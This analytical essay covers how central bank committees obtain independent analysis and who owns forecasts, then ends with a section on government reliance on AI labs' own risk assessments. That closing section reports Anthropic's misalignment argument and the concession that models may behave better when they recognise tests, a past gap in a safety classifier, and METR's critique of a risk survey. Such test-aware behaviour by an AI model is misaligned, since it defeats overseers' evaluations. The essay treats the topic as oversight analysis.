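The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members. In 2001, according to the Bank, five were Bank executives and four were outsiders appointed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister. Each member answered individually for their vote.

The outsiders, known as external members, had little support when the committee began in 1997. One of them recalled in an Economics Observatory piece that nearly all of them soon had to base themselves at the Bank, where they were at first "completely on their own, with no support staff". By 1999 the lack of staff had led to a dispute over research support. The Bank of England (2000) later described the settlement, but not what the external members had originally requested. From December 1999 each of them had two economists, eight in all.

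Kohn, then a senior official at the Federal Reserve Board, arrived a few months later to conduct a review, commissioned by the Bank's non-executive directors, of how the staff supported the committee. He interviewed every member and sat in on the meetings that produced the May forecast, but not on the interest rate decisions. He thought the settlement had improved relations between the staff and the external members, and he expected the new analysts to take some pressure off the main staff. He also listed several matters the Bank had not yet worked out.

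External members had broad authority to direct staff work, but a few internal members were responsible for supervising and developing the economists who did it. An economist who helps an external member challenge the chief economist's view of wages may, a year later, want a promotion from managers who report to the chief economist. Kohn wrote that promotion should depend on the quality of the work, whether it was done for an internal or external member. The Bank agreed that promotion must be, and be seen to be, entirely on merit. This is the right principle, but a cautious young economist might not trust it enough to risk their career.

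It was also unclear how much committee members could see of the main staff's unfinished work. By the time a paper is finished, the staff have usually settled the assumptions a critic would most want to question.

Kohn listed a possible "alternative research operation" under the external members as another open question. A rival forecast would have fitted poorly at the Bank, because in early 2000 there was no separate staff forecast. The staff helped the committee build its own forecast, setting out alternatives on disputed points for members to choose between. An external member's analysts could help most just before the meetings where members made these choices, by giving the member a reason to choose one alternative.

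The analysts' work also had to reach the rest of the committee. Kohn called it a key precept that all MPC members share the relevant research, so that they come to the policy meeting with the same knowledge. He added that research has to circulate early enough for other members to evaluate it.

The Bank worried, with good reason, that separate analysts would reduce contact between the committee and the main staff. Staff had told Kohn that they wanted to work closely with external members and that confusion about who could ask for what had made this harder. Many also felt that the committee treated them as suppliers of data and not as experts with opinions worth hearing. An external member who sends every question to two personal economists loses touch with the specialists who know most about wages or exports, and those specialists no longer hear the member's criticism of their work.

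External members dissented before they had their own analysts, so the analysts cannot be what led them to dissent. Willem Buiter and DeAnne Julius, for example, both voted against the majority as external members in 1998. The analysts may have made later dissents better informed, but counting votes would not show that.

### Access without a separate staff in Australia

Australia's central bank had much less open disagreement. The RBA Review (2023), which the government commissioned from an independent panel of three experts, found that the board had not voted against a recommendation from the bank's executives in at least ten years. Most board members were part-timers from outside the bank, and some of them described their role as a "pub test" of how the public would take a decision.

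The schedule gave outside members little chance to challenge the staff's advice. The governor and deputy governor began discussing the economy and policy with the staff about two weeks before a meeting. Outside members received the finished papers, usually with a single recommendation, on the Friday before a Tuesday meeting, which left one working day to question them. The meeting lasted a little under four hours, and members had hardly any contact with staff below assistant governor, the third rank in the bank.

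The panel gave examples from the pandemic, when the RBA had promised to hold the yield on three-year government bonds near a target. Nobody consulted the board about whether to extend the target in September 2020 or whether to stop defending it in October 2021. In mid-2021 senior staff discussed dropping the target, and the board did not hear about that either. Members were partly to blame, because they approved a large program of bond purchases without receiving or requesting a detailed analysis of its costs and risks.

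InvestorDaily's *Lowe rebuts panel’s meek portrayal of board, addresses his future* reported that Philip Lowe, the governor at the time, disputed the panel's portrayal of the board. The absence of adverse votes is weaker evidence for that portrayal than it seems. The old board decided by broad agreement and did not record individual votes, so a governor who sensed resistance could have changed the recommendation before anyone had to vote against it. The missing information about the yield target is harder to dismiss.

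In March 2025 the government replaced the old board with a Monetary Policy Board made up of the governor, the deputy governor, the Secretary to the Treasury (the finance ministry's top official) and six external members. The table compares what the panel found, what it proposed and what the new board has.

| | Old board, as the panel found it | Panel's proposal | New board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings a year | 11 | 8 | 8 |
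| External members' access to staff | Rarely below assistant governor | Staff briefings and direct questions to specialists | Direct access for technical support and extra analysis |
| External members' own analysts | None | A secretariat reporting to them | No provision in the board's charter |
| Outside economists | Panels that advised the RBA's staff | A group of at least 12, convened by the board | A group of up to 12, chosen by RBA staff |
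| Record of votes | None | Published without names | Published without names |

The secretariat is the largest difference between the proposal and the result. The panel wanted a small group of staff who would report directly to the external members, help them develop their views and provide analysis. The RBA's *Progress Report on the Review of the Reserve Bank of Australia*, published in December 2025, describes the recommendation on staff access as addressed but does not mention a secretariat. It lists other improvements: members now meet subject specialists before each board meeting, their papers include alternative scenarios and a summary of what a large group of staff said about the policy choices, and a new Monetary Policy Strategy Department sets out the drawbacks and risks of different decisions.

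These are substantial changes, and they would probably have alerted the board to the debate over the yield target. But the people who provide the analysis still work for the bank the governor runs. The RBA's *Monetary Policy Board Charter April 2025* (2025) makes the governor responsible for the adequacy and integrity of the information the board receives. The board can obtain independent advice at the bank's expense, but normally only with the prior approval of the governor, who chairs it. Members can talk to outsiders without that approval, though an outside professor would not have ready access to the staff's working models.

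The advisory group of outside economists has a similar weakness. The RBA's *Principles of the Monetary Policy Board's Expert Advisory Group* provides for two meetings a year, led by the governor or deputy governor and held well away from the board's policy meetings. RBA staff choose the economists for each meeting to suit the agenda. Eleven attended the first, on 3 June 2026. The group can tell board members that the bank's general view of the economy is unusual, but it cannot test the forecast behind a particular decision.

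In the RBA's *Transcript of Question & Answer Session Economic Conditions and the Outlook*, someone asked Ian Harper, an economist who was an external board member until August 2026, whether interest rates now affected the economy differently. He said the board discussed such matters and quizzed the staff about them, but the staff were better placed to answer. He said his own job was to "make a decision based upon the information that's presented before me". He may simply have been avoiding a remark that would move markets. Still, FOMC members disagreed mostly about how interest rates affect the economy, and an external member with analysts could form a view on that.

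### Disagreement on the new Australian board

Since July 2025 the RBA has published how many members voted each way, and the new board has often split. In the first published vote, it kept its rate at 3.85 percent by six votes to three (MPA, *Why did the RBA decide against cutting interest rates?*). In March 2026 it raised the rate by five votes to four. Governor Michele Bullock said all members agreed that another increase was needed and differed only over its timing (Shteyman, *RBA to air board's disagreement in meeting minutes*). In November 2026 the board raised the rate to 4.85 percent, again by six to three (The Bull, *RBA Minutes Reveal Divided Board*, 2026). The three who voted against the increase feared that the economy was close to a sharper downturn (Tchetchenian, *RBA board members concerned economy on precipice of 'sharper' downturn*, 2026).

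The RBA does not disclose how each member votes, but the March vote was five to four, and only three of the nine members hold their seats by virtue of their office. The majority must therefore have included at least two external members, and the minority at least one. So the external members disagreed with one another, even though they had received the same papers and could question the same staff.

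So outside members can reach different conclusions without separate analysts. But better access to staff may not have caused the splits, because the board's membership, voting method and meeting schedule also changed within a few years of the panel's report. Nobody knows how often the old board would have split if it had counted votes. The panel had also complained that the old external members had less economic expertise than their counterparts abroad, and the new ones include two academic macroeconomists.

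Australia's published vote totals also do not show whether anyone has voted against the governor. In a six-to-three vote, the losing side could be three external members or the governor, the deputy governor and the Treasury Secretary. Researchers therefore cannot compare the votes of external and internal members as they can for the Bank of England, which attaches names to votes.

One Australian board member, the Treasury Secretary, has always had separate analysts, with access to the Treasury's own economists and forecasts. Former board members told the panel that they valued the perspective this gave the Secretary. To protect it, the panel recommended that the Secretary, unlike the external members, stay out of the RBA's internal discussions and have no direct access to its staff.

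Yet the Secretary also sat on the old board during the decade when it never voted against the executives. The Secretary may have influenced the recommendation before it reached a vote. But having one member with a separate forecast was evidently not enough to produce open disagreement on a board that worked by consensus and gave its other outside members too little time and information.

### What a small team can check

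Separate analysts are poor value for money if they repeat the main staff's work. Eight economists cannot reproduce the work of a central bank's forecasting department, and even a good second forecast would add little if it made the same errors as the first, as the staff and Blue Chip forecasts largely did. A small team is more useful for testing a particular assumption.

Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 2.5 percent with unemployment at 4 percent. The staff think inflation would hold steady at 4.5 percent unemployment, and that each percentage point of unemployment below that rate adds 0.4 points to inflation. The tight labor market then accounts for 0.2 points of their forecast. A member's analyst finds reasons to think the steady rate is 5 percent, which doubles the contribution to 0.4 points and raises the forecast to 2.7 percent. Because the analyst changed only that number, the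 committee can argue about the evidence for 4.5 or 5 percent, which is a much better use of its time than comparing two forecasts that differ for many reasons.

This kind of check needs access to the staff's model, and the access has a price. In 2021 the main fault was in the Federal Reserve staff's equation itself, so an analyst who reran it with better numbers would still have missed most of the inflation. Somebody had to ask whether an equation with no term for shortages could describe an economy that was short of computer chips. (The models themselves can also be in poor shape, as Ben Bernanke found when he reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024.)

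People who trained at the same universities and joined the same bank are less likely to ask such a question. The Bank of England's main staff were also fairly young when Kohn visited, and had little experience because turnover was high. Analysts drawn from the same pool could do more work for a member but might not bring new ideas. Hiring some analysts for a few years from universities, businesses or other central banks would help. It would also ease the promotion problem, because someone who plans to leave has less reason to please the bank's managers.

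Members also need enough expertise and time to use their own analysts. The Australian panel heard that the old board's limited expertise had reduced demand for technical research inside the RBA. The panel expected external members of the new board to spend about a day a week on monetary policy, up from a day or two a month, while their counterparts at the Bank of England spent about three days a week. In one day a week, a member can read an analyst's note and ask a good question about it, but can hardly supervise a research program.

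### When analysts become advocates

An economist who works for one member will sometimes come under pressure to find support for what that member already thinks. David Garvin and Michael Roberto, whose distinction between inquiry and advocacy Warsh adopted, observed that advocates present information selectively and withhold data that conflict with their case. Separate analysts could push a committee toward either inquiry or advocacy.

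Analysts are probably most likely to become advocates when they serve a single person. The secretariat that the Australian panel proposed would have served all six external members, who disagree with one another, so it could not easily have become an advocate for one view. It might instead have created a lasting division between the external members and the executives. Whole research departments can also become advocates. The St. Louis Fed argued through the 1960s and 1970s that the Federal Reserve should control the money supply, well before most of the FOMC took the idea seriously.

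That example also shows why a committee might tolerate some advocacy. The main staff are unlikely to develop an argument they think is wrong, and the other members cannot judge it until somebody has worked it out properly. Advocacy is most useful when the committee can see the evidence on both sides, so an analyst could circulate the conclusion with its data and calculations a few days before the meeting, and the main staff could reply in writing.

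The Australian panel proposed something similar for disagreements within the main staff. Australian government departments can attach comments to one another's cabinet proposals, and the panel suggested that the RBA's departments might do the same with the policy paper that goes to the board. This would cost far less than a separate team and draw on people who already know the data and the models. But they would be criticizing their own bosses, so its success would depend heavily on how the bank treated them afterwards. In mid-2021, months before the bank stopped defending its yield target, the board could have learned from such comments that senior staff were discussing an end to it.

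## Who should own and publish the forecast

When committee members' analysts find a fault in the staff's numbers, the members must still decide how to treat the bank's official forecast. If the committee has approved it, members who challenge it are contradicting something they approved. They can disagree openly with a forecast that belongs to the staff, but they can also disown it once it turns out to be wrong. Central banks handle this in three main ways.

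### Staff, committee or both

At the European Central Bank (ECB), the staff own the projection. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, reported that they prepare it with little or no input from policymakers, who do not formally approve it. The ECB publishes the projection, and policymakers make their own assessment of the risks. Because the staff are responsible for the numbers, a policymaker who expects higher inflation than the staff project can say so without contradicting anything the committee has endorsed. Policymakers are still accountable for relying on the projection.

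The Bank of England's forecast traditionally belonged to the MPC, although the staff did most of the work. The staff began by updating the previous forecast. Three to four weeks before the policy meeting, MPC members joined them to question the assumptions and add their own judgments. In recent years, for example, members raised the forecasts for wages and inflation because they thought past inflation was feeding into pay more strongly than the models predicted. The committee approved the final version in the week before it voted.

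The Bank of England called the forecast the committee's "best collective judgement", a phrase nobody had defined. All nine members were jointly responsible for the forecast, so in practice it was hard to hold any one of them accountable for it. They could vote against an interest rate decision by name but had no formal way to dissent from the forecast. Anyone who disagreed with it had to say so in a speech or in testimony to Parliament.

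The Federal Reserve has both kinds of forecast, the staff's secret one and the participants' own unnamed ones in the SEP.

| | ECB | Bank of England, traditional practice | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the public sees | The staff's | The committee's | Each participant's, unnamed |
| Who answers for an error | The staff, and policymakers for relying on them | The whole committee | The staff, years later; participants, once their names come out after ten years |
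| How a member can show disagreement | Speeches and the risk assessment | Speeches, testimony and a named vote on rates | A different number in the SEP, speeches and a named vote on rates |

Bernanke thought the ECB and the Federal Reserve probably left forecasting to the staff because their committees were large and geographically dispersed, which made it hard for members to write a forecast together. Some smaller committees also separate themselves from the staff forecast. At the Bank of Canada, the staff present a complete forecast in private, and the policymakers then publish a consensus version of their own.

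Ownership seems to have made little difference to accuracy. Bernanke compared forecasts of inflation a year ahead. From 2015 to 2019 the typical miss was 0.64 percentage points at the Bank of England and 0.67 at the ECB. From spring 2021 to autumn 2023 it rose to 4.60 at the Bank and 4.99 at the ECB. The two banks were forecasting different economies, so the small differences mean little. Private forecasters of British inflation are a fairer comparison. Their typical miss in the later period was 4.67, and their errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's. Despite the hours MPC members spent on it, the Bank's forecast was about as accurate as a survey of private forecasters. If committee ownership is worthwhile, it must be because it improves members' discussions or makes them easier to hold to account.

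### What Bernanke found at the Bank of England

Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, conducted about 60 interviews for his review and spent three weeks at the Bank of England before its November 2023 policy decision. He did not blame the Bank for missing the surge in inflation, since nearly everyone had missed it. The most serious problems he found were in the staff's forecasting tools.

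Some of the software was out of date, and staff had to move results between models by hand. The main model, COMPASS, was built on the assumption that the public would always expect 2 percent inflation in the long run. Staff trusted it so little that they no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rates. Producing the next forecast took so much effort that they had little time to repair the models or work out what would happen under different assumptions. A member who wanted to challenge an assumption could therefore have trouble getting the calculation done, regardless of who owned the forecast.

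Bernanke also criticized the practice of starting each forecast from the previous one. Judgments piled up from round to round, and repeated corrections could hide a fault in the underlying model. He wanted the staff to trace large errors to their sources and discuss with members whether the model needed to change.

This would also provide a test for groupthink, which Warsh had suspected at the Federal Reserve. Bernanke thought groupthink was probably not the problem if the errors came from unforeseeable events, such as a jump in energy prices. Repeated failure to correct a faulty model or judgment would be more worrying. The test is useful, but it would not detect conformity in how a committee prepares for events that nobody can predict.

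Bank staff have since done much of this work in the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than eight points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The staff attributed about half of that error to later increases in energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. But after 2022 the forecasts for inflation and wages two or three years ahead were repeatedly too low, and the staff could not fully explain this by outside shocks. By Bernanke's test, the failure to predict the peak is little evidence of groupthink, but the later errors are at least reason to suspect it.

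### Owning a forecast but not its assumptions

The MPC owned its forecast, but by convention it took several assumptions from elsewhere. It assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by market prices, and that the government would do only what it had already announced. This let members avoid predicting their own decisions or the government's, but it also meant they sometimes published forecasts they probably did not believe.

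In February 2021, most people expected the government to extend its furlough scheme, which was paying the wages of workers whom employers might otherwise have laid off. The government had not yet announced an extension, so the Bank of England's forecast assumed that the scheme would end and projected high unemployment. In November 2022, the Bank projected a long recession, in large part because its forecast used the interest rates that markets expected, which were probably higher than those the committee expected.

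Basing the forecast on the interest rates markets expect causes a further problem, because readers treat the inflation forecast as a comment on those rates. Suppose markets expect a rate of 4.5 percent, and the staff calculate that this would bring inflation down to 1.7 percent in three years, below the 2 percent target. If the committee publishes 1.7 percent, it is telling markets that it expects to set lower rates. A committee that doesn't want to say this can assume that consumers will spend more, mainly to bring the forecast back up to 2 percent and avoid upsetting markets.

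Alan Taylor, an external member of the MPC since 2024, believes that something like this happened. In *Central reservations* (2026), he argued that forecasts made on the market path had relied on extra demand to keep inflation near the target, and that this demand never arrived. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank kept lowering its inflation forecasts and raising its estimates of slack. Taylor thought the market path implied excessively tight policy, so a colleague who worried more about inflation might explain the same errors differently. Committee ownership still has the weakness he identifies, because policymakers who publish a forecast in their own name have to consider how markets will react to it as well as whether it is right.

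### What the Bank has changed

Bernanke made twelve recommendations. Four concerned data, software and models. In others, he called for better use of experienced staff, regular analysis of errors and alternative scenarios at every forecast. He also wanted the MPC to publish some of the scenarios, give the central forecast less prominence and drop its fan charts, which showed the range of likely outcomes as shaded bands. His last recommendation was to fix the data, software and models first. He left open whether the MPC should publish its own interest rate path, and he did not propose giving the staff ownership of the forecast. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from economists who follow the Bank and listed both issues among those his review had not addressed.

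The Bank promised to act on all twelve recommendations, and then also changed who owns the forecast. Its published forecasts used to represent the MPC's best collective judgment. They are now projections that start from a staff proposal and that a majority of the committee accepts as a reasonable baseline. Members in the minority no longer have to pretend to share a collective view. But "reasonable" is a lower standard than "best", and the new wording makes it easier for everyone to disown a bad forecast, because the staff can say they only proposed it and the majority can say they only found it reasonable.

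Members now also publish paragraphs under their own names. In February 2026 Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote that he saw "scope for some further easing of policy" but did not expect to cut rates at any particular meeting (reported by the financial news service MNI, 2026). Members can now regularly put their names to different views of the outlook, which the old forecast did not allow.

The Bank went further in April 2026, after conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, by publishing three scenarios and no central forecast. Scenario A assumed that energy prices would follow the path that markets expected and have little further effect on wages and other prices. Scenario B assumed a longer energy shock with a moderate further effect. Scenario C assumed a severe shock with a strong further effect. Because both assumptions changed from each scenario to the next, outsiders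 could not tell how much each one mattered.

Two members supplied some of what was missing. Megan Greene combined the energy prices of Scenario B with a stronger effect on wages and prices, which gave a more worrying outlook for inflation. Taylor published what the traditional baseline would have been, and it lay between A and B. He doubted that inflation would spread to wages when the labor market was so weak. Anyone comparing their speeches could see which assumption they disagreed about. Bernanke had suggested that members use scenarios in this way.

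Taylor nevertheless thought the central forecast was indispensable, because staff cannot build a scenario without a baseline to depart from. It is also hard to hold a committee accountable if it publishes three scenarios without saying how likely each one is, because it can hardly be proved wrong. Taylor suggested adding probabilities. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) again included a central projection, alongside scenarios and model-based simulations of policy.

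The slower work was unfinished in mid-2026. The staff had improved how COMPASS handled energy, but Taylor was still calling for a better account of the labor market and a second large model. The baseline still followed market interest rates. Taylor welcomed the transfer of responsibility to the staff but said that a clean separation between their role and the committee's was "still some way off".

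### Three proposals for the Federal Reserve

In the United States the argument is about what the FOMC should publish, especially the dot plot. In *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (Money and Banking, 2026), Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz compared three proposals, including their own. All three are meant to show the committee's reaction function, which is how it would change interest rates if inflation, unemployment or growth turned out differently than expected. If investors understand this, borrowing costs can start to adjust as soon as a shock arrives, before the committee meets.

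Bernanke proposes that the Federal Reserve publish a quarterly *Economic Review* built around a single baseline forecast owned by the Board staff. The staff would add scenarios showing how policy might respond if the economy departed from the baseline. Participants would continue to submit their individual projections, at least at first. Unlike the medians in the SEP, the staff's numbers for growth, inflation and interest rates would be consistent with one another.

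Cecchetti and Schoenholtz object that the staff forecast is not the policymakers' forecast. If it is wrong year after year, no policymaker is responsible for the error, except possibly the chair, who oversees the staff. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would keep the focus on individual forecasts and publish each participant's projections for inflation, unemployment, growth and interest rates together, with the participant's name. The Federal Reserve already collects this information, but it waits five years to show which projections came from the same participant and ten years to release the names.

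An invented example shows what the links would add:

| Projection for next year, percent | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Unemployment | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Interest rate | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Today's dot plot would show identical dots for policymakers A and B, who both want a rate of 4.5 percent. A version that linked each dot to the same policymaker's inflation forecast would show that A wants that rate because A expects high inflation, while B wants it even though B expects inflation much closer to the target. If inflation then heads for 3.5 percent, A has no reason to want a different rate, but B will probably want a higher one.

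The links would not show whether B wants such a high rate because B dislikes inflation more or because B has a different view of how the economy works. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would partly address this by asking every participant how they would respond to the same scenarios, particularly extreme ones.

Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy would have the FOMC produce the scenarios itself, through the process it now uses for the SEP. The committee would publish illustrative policy responses without committing to them. In Bernanke's version, the staff describe how they think policymakers would react, and may be wrong. If the committee produced the scenarios, policymakers would describe their own reactions and could later have to explain why they did something else. But nineteen people would have to agree on a set of scenarios. Even on the nine-member MPC, two members soon felt the need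 to supplement the three scenarios the committee had published.

The objection to staff ownership is weaker than Cecchetti and Schoenholtz suggest. Policymakers can answer for relying on a forecast they did not write if the public can see it. If the Federal Reserve had published its staff forecast in 2021, Congress could have asked each policymaker that year whether they accepted it and what they would do if it was too low. Secrecy prevented those questions more than staff ownership did.

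Publication also has drawbacks. A chair who knows that the staff forecast will make headlines has a stronger reason to influence it, and staff can be sensitive to such pressure, judging by the recollections of Enzler and Axilrod. Attaching participants' names to their forecasts could also make them more cautious. Nunes found that the committee's published inflation forecasts leaned toward less accurate private ones, and participants who must defend their forecasts by name may stay even closer to what others predict.

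The proposals can be combined, and Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would also add the staff forecast to the SEP. If the Fed published the staff baseline and policymakers' named forecasts on the same day, anyone could see who had departed from the staff and in which direction. Within a year or two, researchers could start checking whether the departures helped, instead of waiting a decade for the names.

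### Why Warsh wants the Fed to say less

Kevin Warsh wants the Federal Reserve to say less publicly. When he declined to submit projections in June 2026, he told reporters that this was consistent with his long-held views on the SEP "at least as currently structured", and that a dot did not help him conduct policy. He still encouraged his colleagues to submit theirs because the committee had committed itself to the exercise. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), a reporter pointed out that markets had taken the nine dots for a rate increase as guidance. Warsh replied that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil, with big erasers, and did not feel bound by them.

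Warsh's *In Our Time* (2026) gave fuller reasons in August. He said that forward guidance, or advance signals about future rate decisions, had been essential in the 2008 financial crisis but had outlasted its purpose. Policymakers who have half-promised a rate path find it harder to change course. Citing the Romers' retrospective, he suggested that guidance might have slowed the response to inflation in 2021.

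Warsh also fears what he called a "hall-of-mirrors problem". If the committee signals that it will leave rates alone, traders set prices accordingly. The committee then takes those prices as evidence that investors see no danger, when the prices only reflect its own signal. Warsh considers market prices probably the most important information a central banker has, so he wants traders to study the economy instead of the Federal Reserve. He cited a study by the Board economist Eric Engstrom, which found some evidence that investors and survey respondents move away from old SEP projections too slowly and make predictable errors as a result.

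When asked to publish at least a reaction function, Warsh answers that nobody understands the economy well enough to write a reliable one, and that using forecasts to illustrate it works "better in theory than in practice". This is a good argument against a formula, but it is less persuasive against scenarios, which exist because the future is uncertain and can show how policymakers' answers differ. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz add that investors will try to guess the reaction function anyway, from whatever signals remain. The June dots for a rate increase were informative, since the committee raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September.

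Warsh's concern about guidance complicates Bernanke's plan, because a staff baseline has to assume a path for interest rates. If the staff publish the path they expect, markets will read it as guidance. If they use the market's path instead, the Federal Reserve has the problem Taylor described in London. The staff could reduce the difficulty by publishing two or three paths without favoring one, much as Svensson recommended for the committee's private use. Investors would still try to work out which path the staff expected.

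Warsh has supported some forms of openness. In a 2014 review for the Bank of England, he recommended that the MPC publish its minutes on the day of the decision, and the Bank adopted the idea. But at his first meeting as FOMC chair, members received a single policy proposal instead of the usual range of alternatives. He thought this deepened the discussion, though it also left members who disagreed without a drafted alternative to support.

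### The task forces

In June Warsh announced five task forces, on communications, the balance sheet, data, productivity and jobs, and inflation frameworks. The communications group will review the SEP along with press conferences, minutes and transcripts. The inflation frameworks group will study what drives inflation, but Warsh excluded the 2 percent target from its work. Halaschak (2026) reported in *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* that the members include academics and chief executives. Specialists from the Federal Reserve's staff support them.

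The task forces can only make recommendations. Warsh said the nineteen policymakers would make the decisions, and he hoped most or all of the groups would finish by the end of the year. In August he called his early conversations with their leaders encouraging but said recommendations would come later. His opening statement to the press on October 28 did not mention the task forces. They do not appear to have published any recommendations by early December 2026, and the SEP still included anonymous dots.

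## How governments depend on AI labs' own risk assessments

An FOMC member who doubts the staff forecast can compare it with private ones. Officials who want to know how dangerous a new AI model is have much less to check the developer's assessment against, because the developer usually runs most of the tests, keeps the records and decides what to publish.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes two kinds of assessment. A system card comes out with a new model and describes the tests run before its release. A risk report covers several models and gives an overall assessment of their risk, with the reasoning behind it.

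### Anthropic's argument for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers. A model might work against its developers while they rely on it for important tasks, which Anthropic calls misalignment. Models might automate research, including AI research, so that new dangers arrive very quickly. They might also help someone produce chemical or biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic formalized its argument about misalignment more than its arguments about the other two dangers.

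That argument consists of eight claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misbehavior it knows about should do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the misbehavior it has missed. It bases these claims on tests of what the models can do and how they behave, knowledge of how it trained them, and automated monitoring of its employees' use of Claude.

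Anthropic claims, for example, that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything it does. It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the actual training process and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

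Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each of the four arguments cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. But the arguments from earlier models' good record and current models' good test results would both fail if models behave better when they recognize a test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation and concedes that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

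Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for its September models attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report reading it for the cybers* (2026), a blog commentary, explains that the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests of research tasks. It also points out that hacking has no chapter or formal rating, and that Anthropic disclosed that it had earlier failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier. A company that only wanted to look good would have left that out, but outsiders still know about the gap because Anthropic chose to tell them.

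Anthropic's own staff write its risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) listed four authors and two internal reviewers. The August misalignment chapter also includes a review by Claude, a questionable choice of reviewer because the chapter is about whether Claude can be trusted.

The company also decides whether the conclusion is good enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the voluntary policy behind the reports, recommends that third parties eventually judge whether labs' safety arguments are adequate. For now, the main check on management is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint Anthropic directors. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 to let the Trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

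A worse rating would also have less automatic effect than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful labs paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but under the new policy a worse rating no longer commits Anthropic to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

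### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He wanted the kind of rigor found in nuclear plants.

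Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. In an NPR interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he repeated that the culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

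Both could be right, because a company can improve its safeguards every month and still launch too early. Robinson is only one former employee, but few people know more about how those reports were produced. An official who has only the finished report can't settle the matter, because test results don't show how much time the staff had or how hard anyone looked for a reason to delay.

### What the law requires

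California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

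California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it does not require an outside audit or give state officials a routine way to test models themselves, and companies may redact trade secrets and security details. The state can therefore punish a false assessment, but will usually learn of one only through an insider or an accident.

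The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a code of practice under which developers also send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers allow European officials to check almost anything in a lab's assessment, but to use them they need people who know which records to ask for and can interpret them.

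GovAI describes the labs' existing frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its long risk reports come from its voluntary policy. That policy went through five versions between February and July 2026.

### What an outside review changed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The best documented of these reviews, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concerns the claim in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

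Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 2 percent chance and someone who saw a 45 percent chance would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

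Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer from the rest, and Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried about the survey's wording, because a heading described the capabilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

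METR also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research. For instance, models could run all the experiments while people only chose the direction. Better survey questions would not have fixed this problem.

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of the pace of research, and METR could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate but accepted the report's conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

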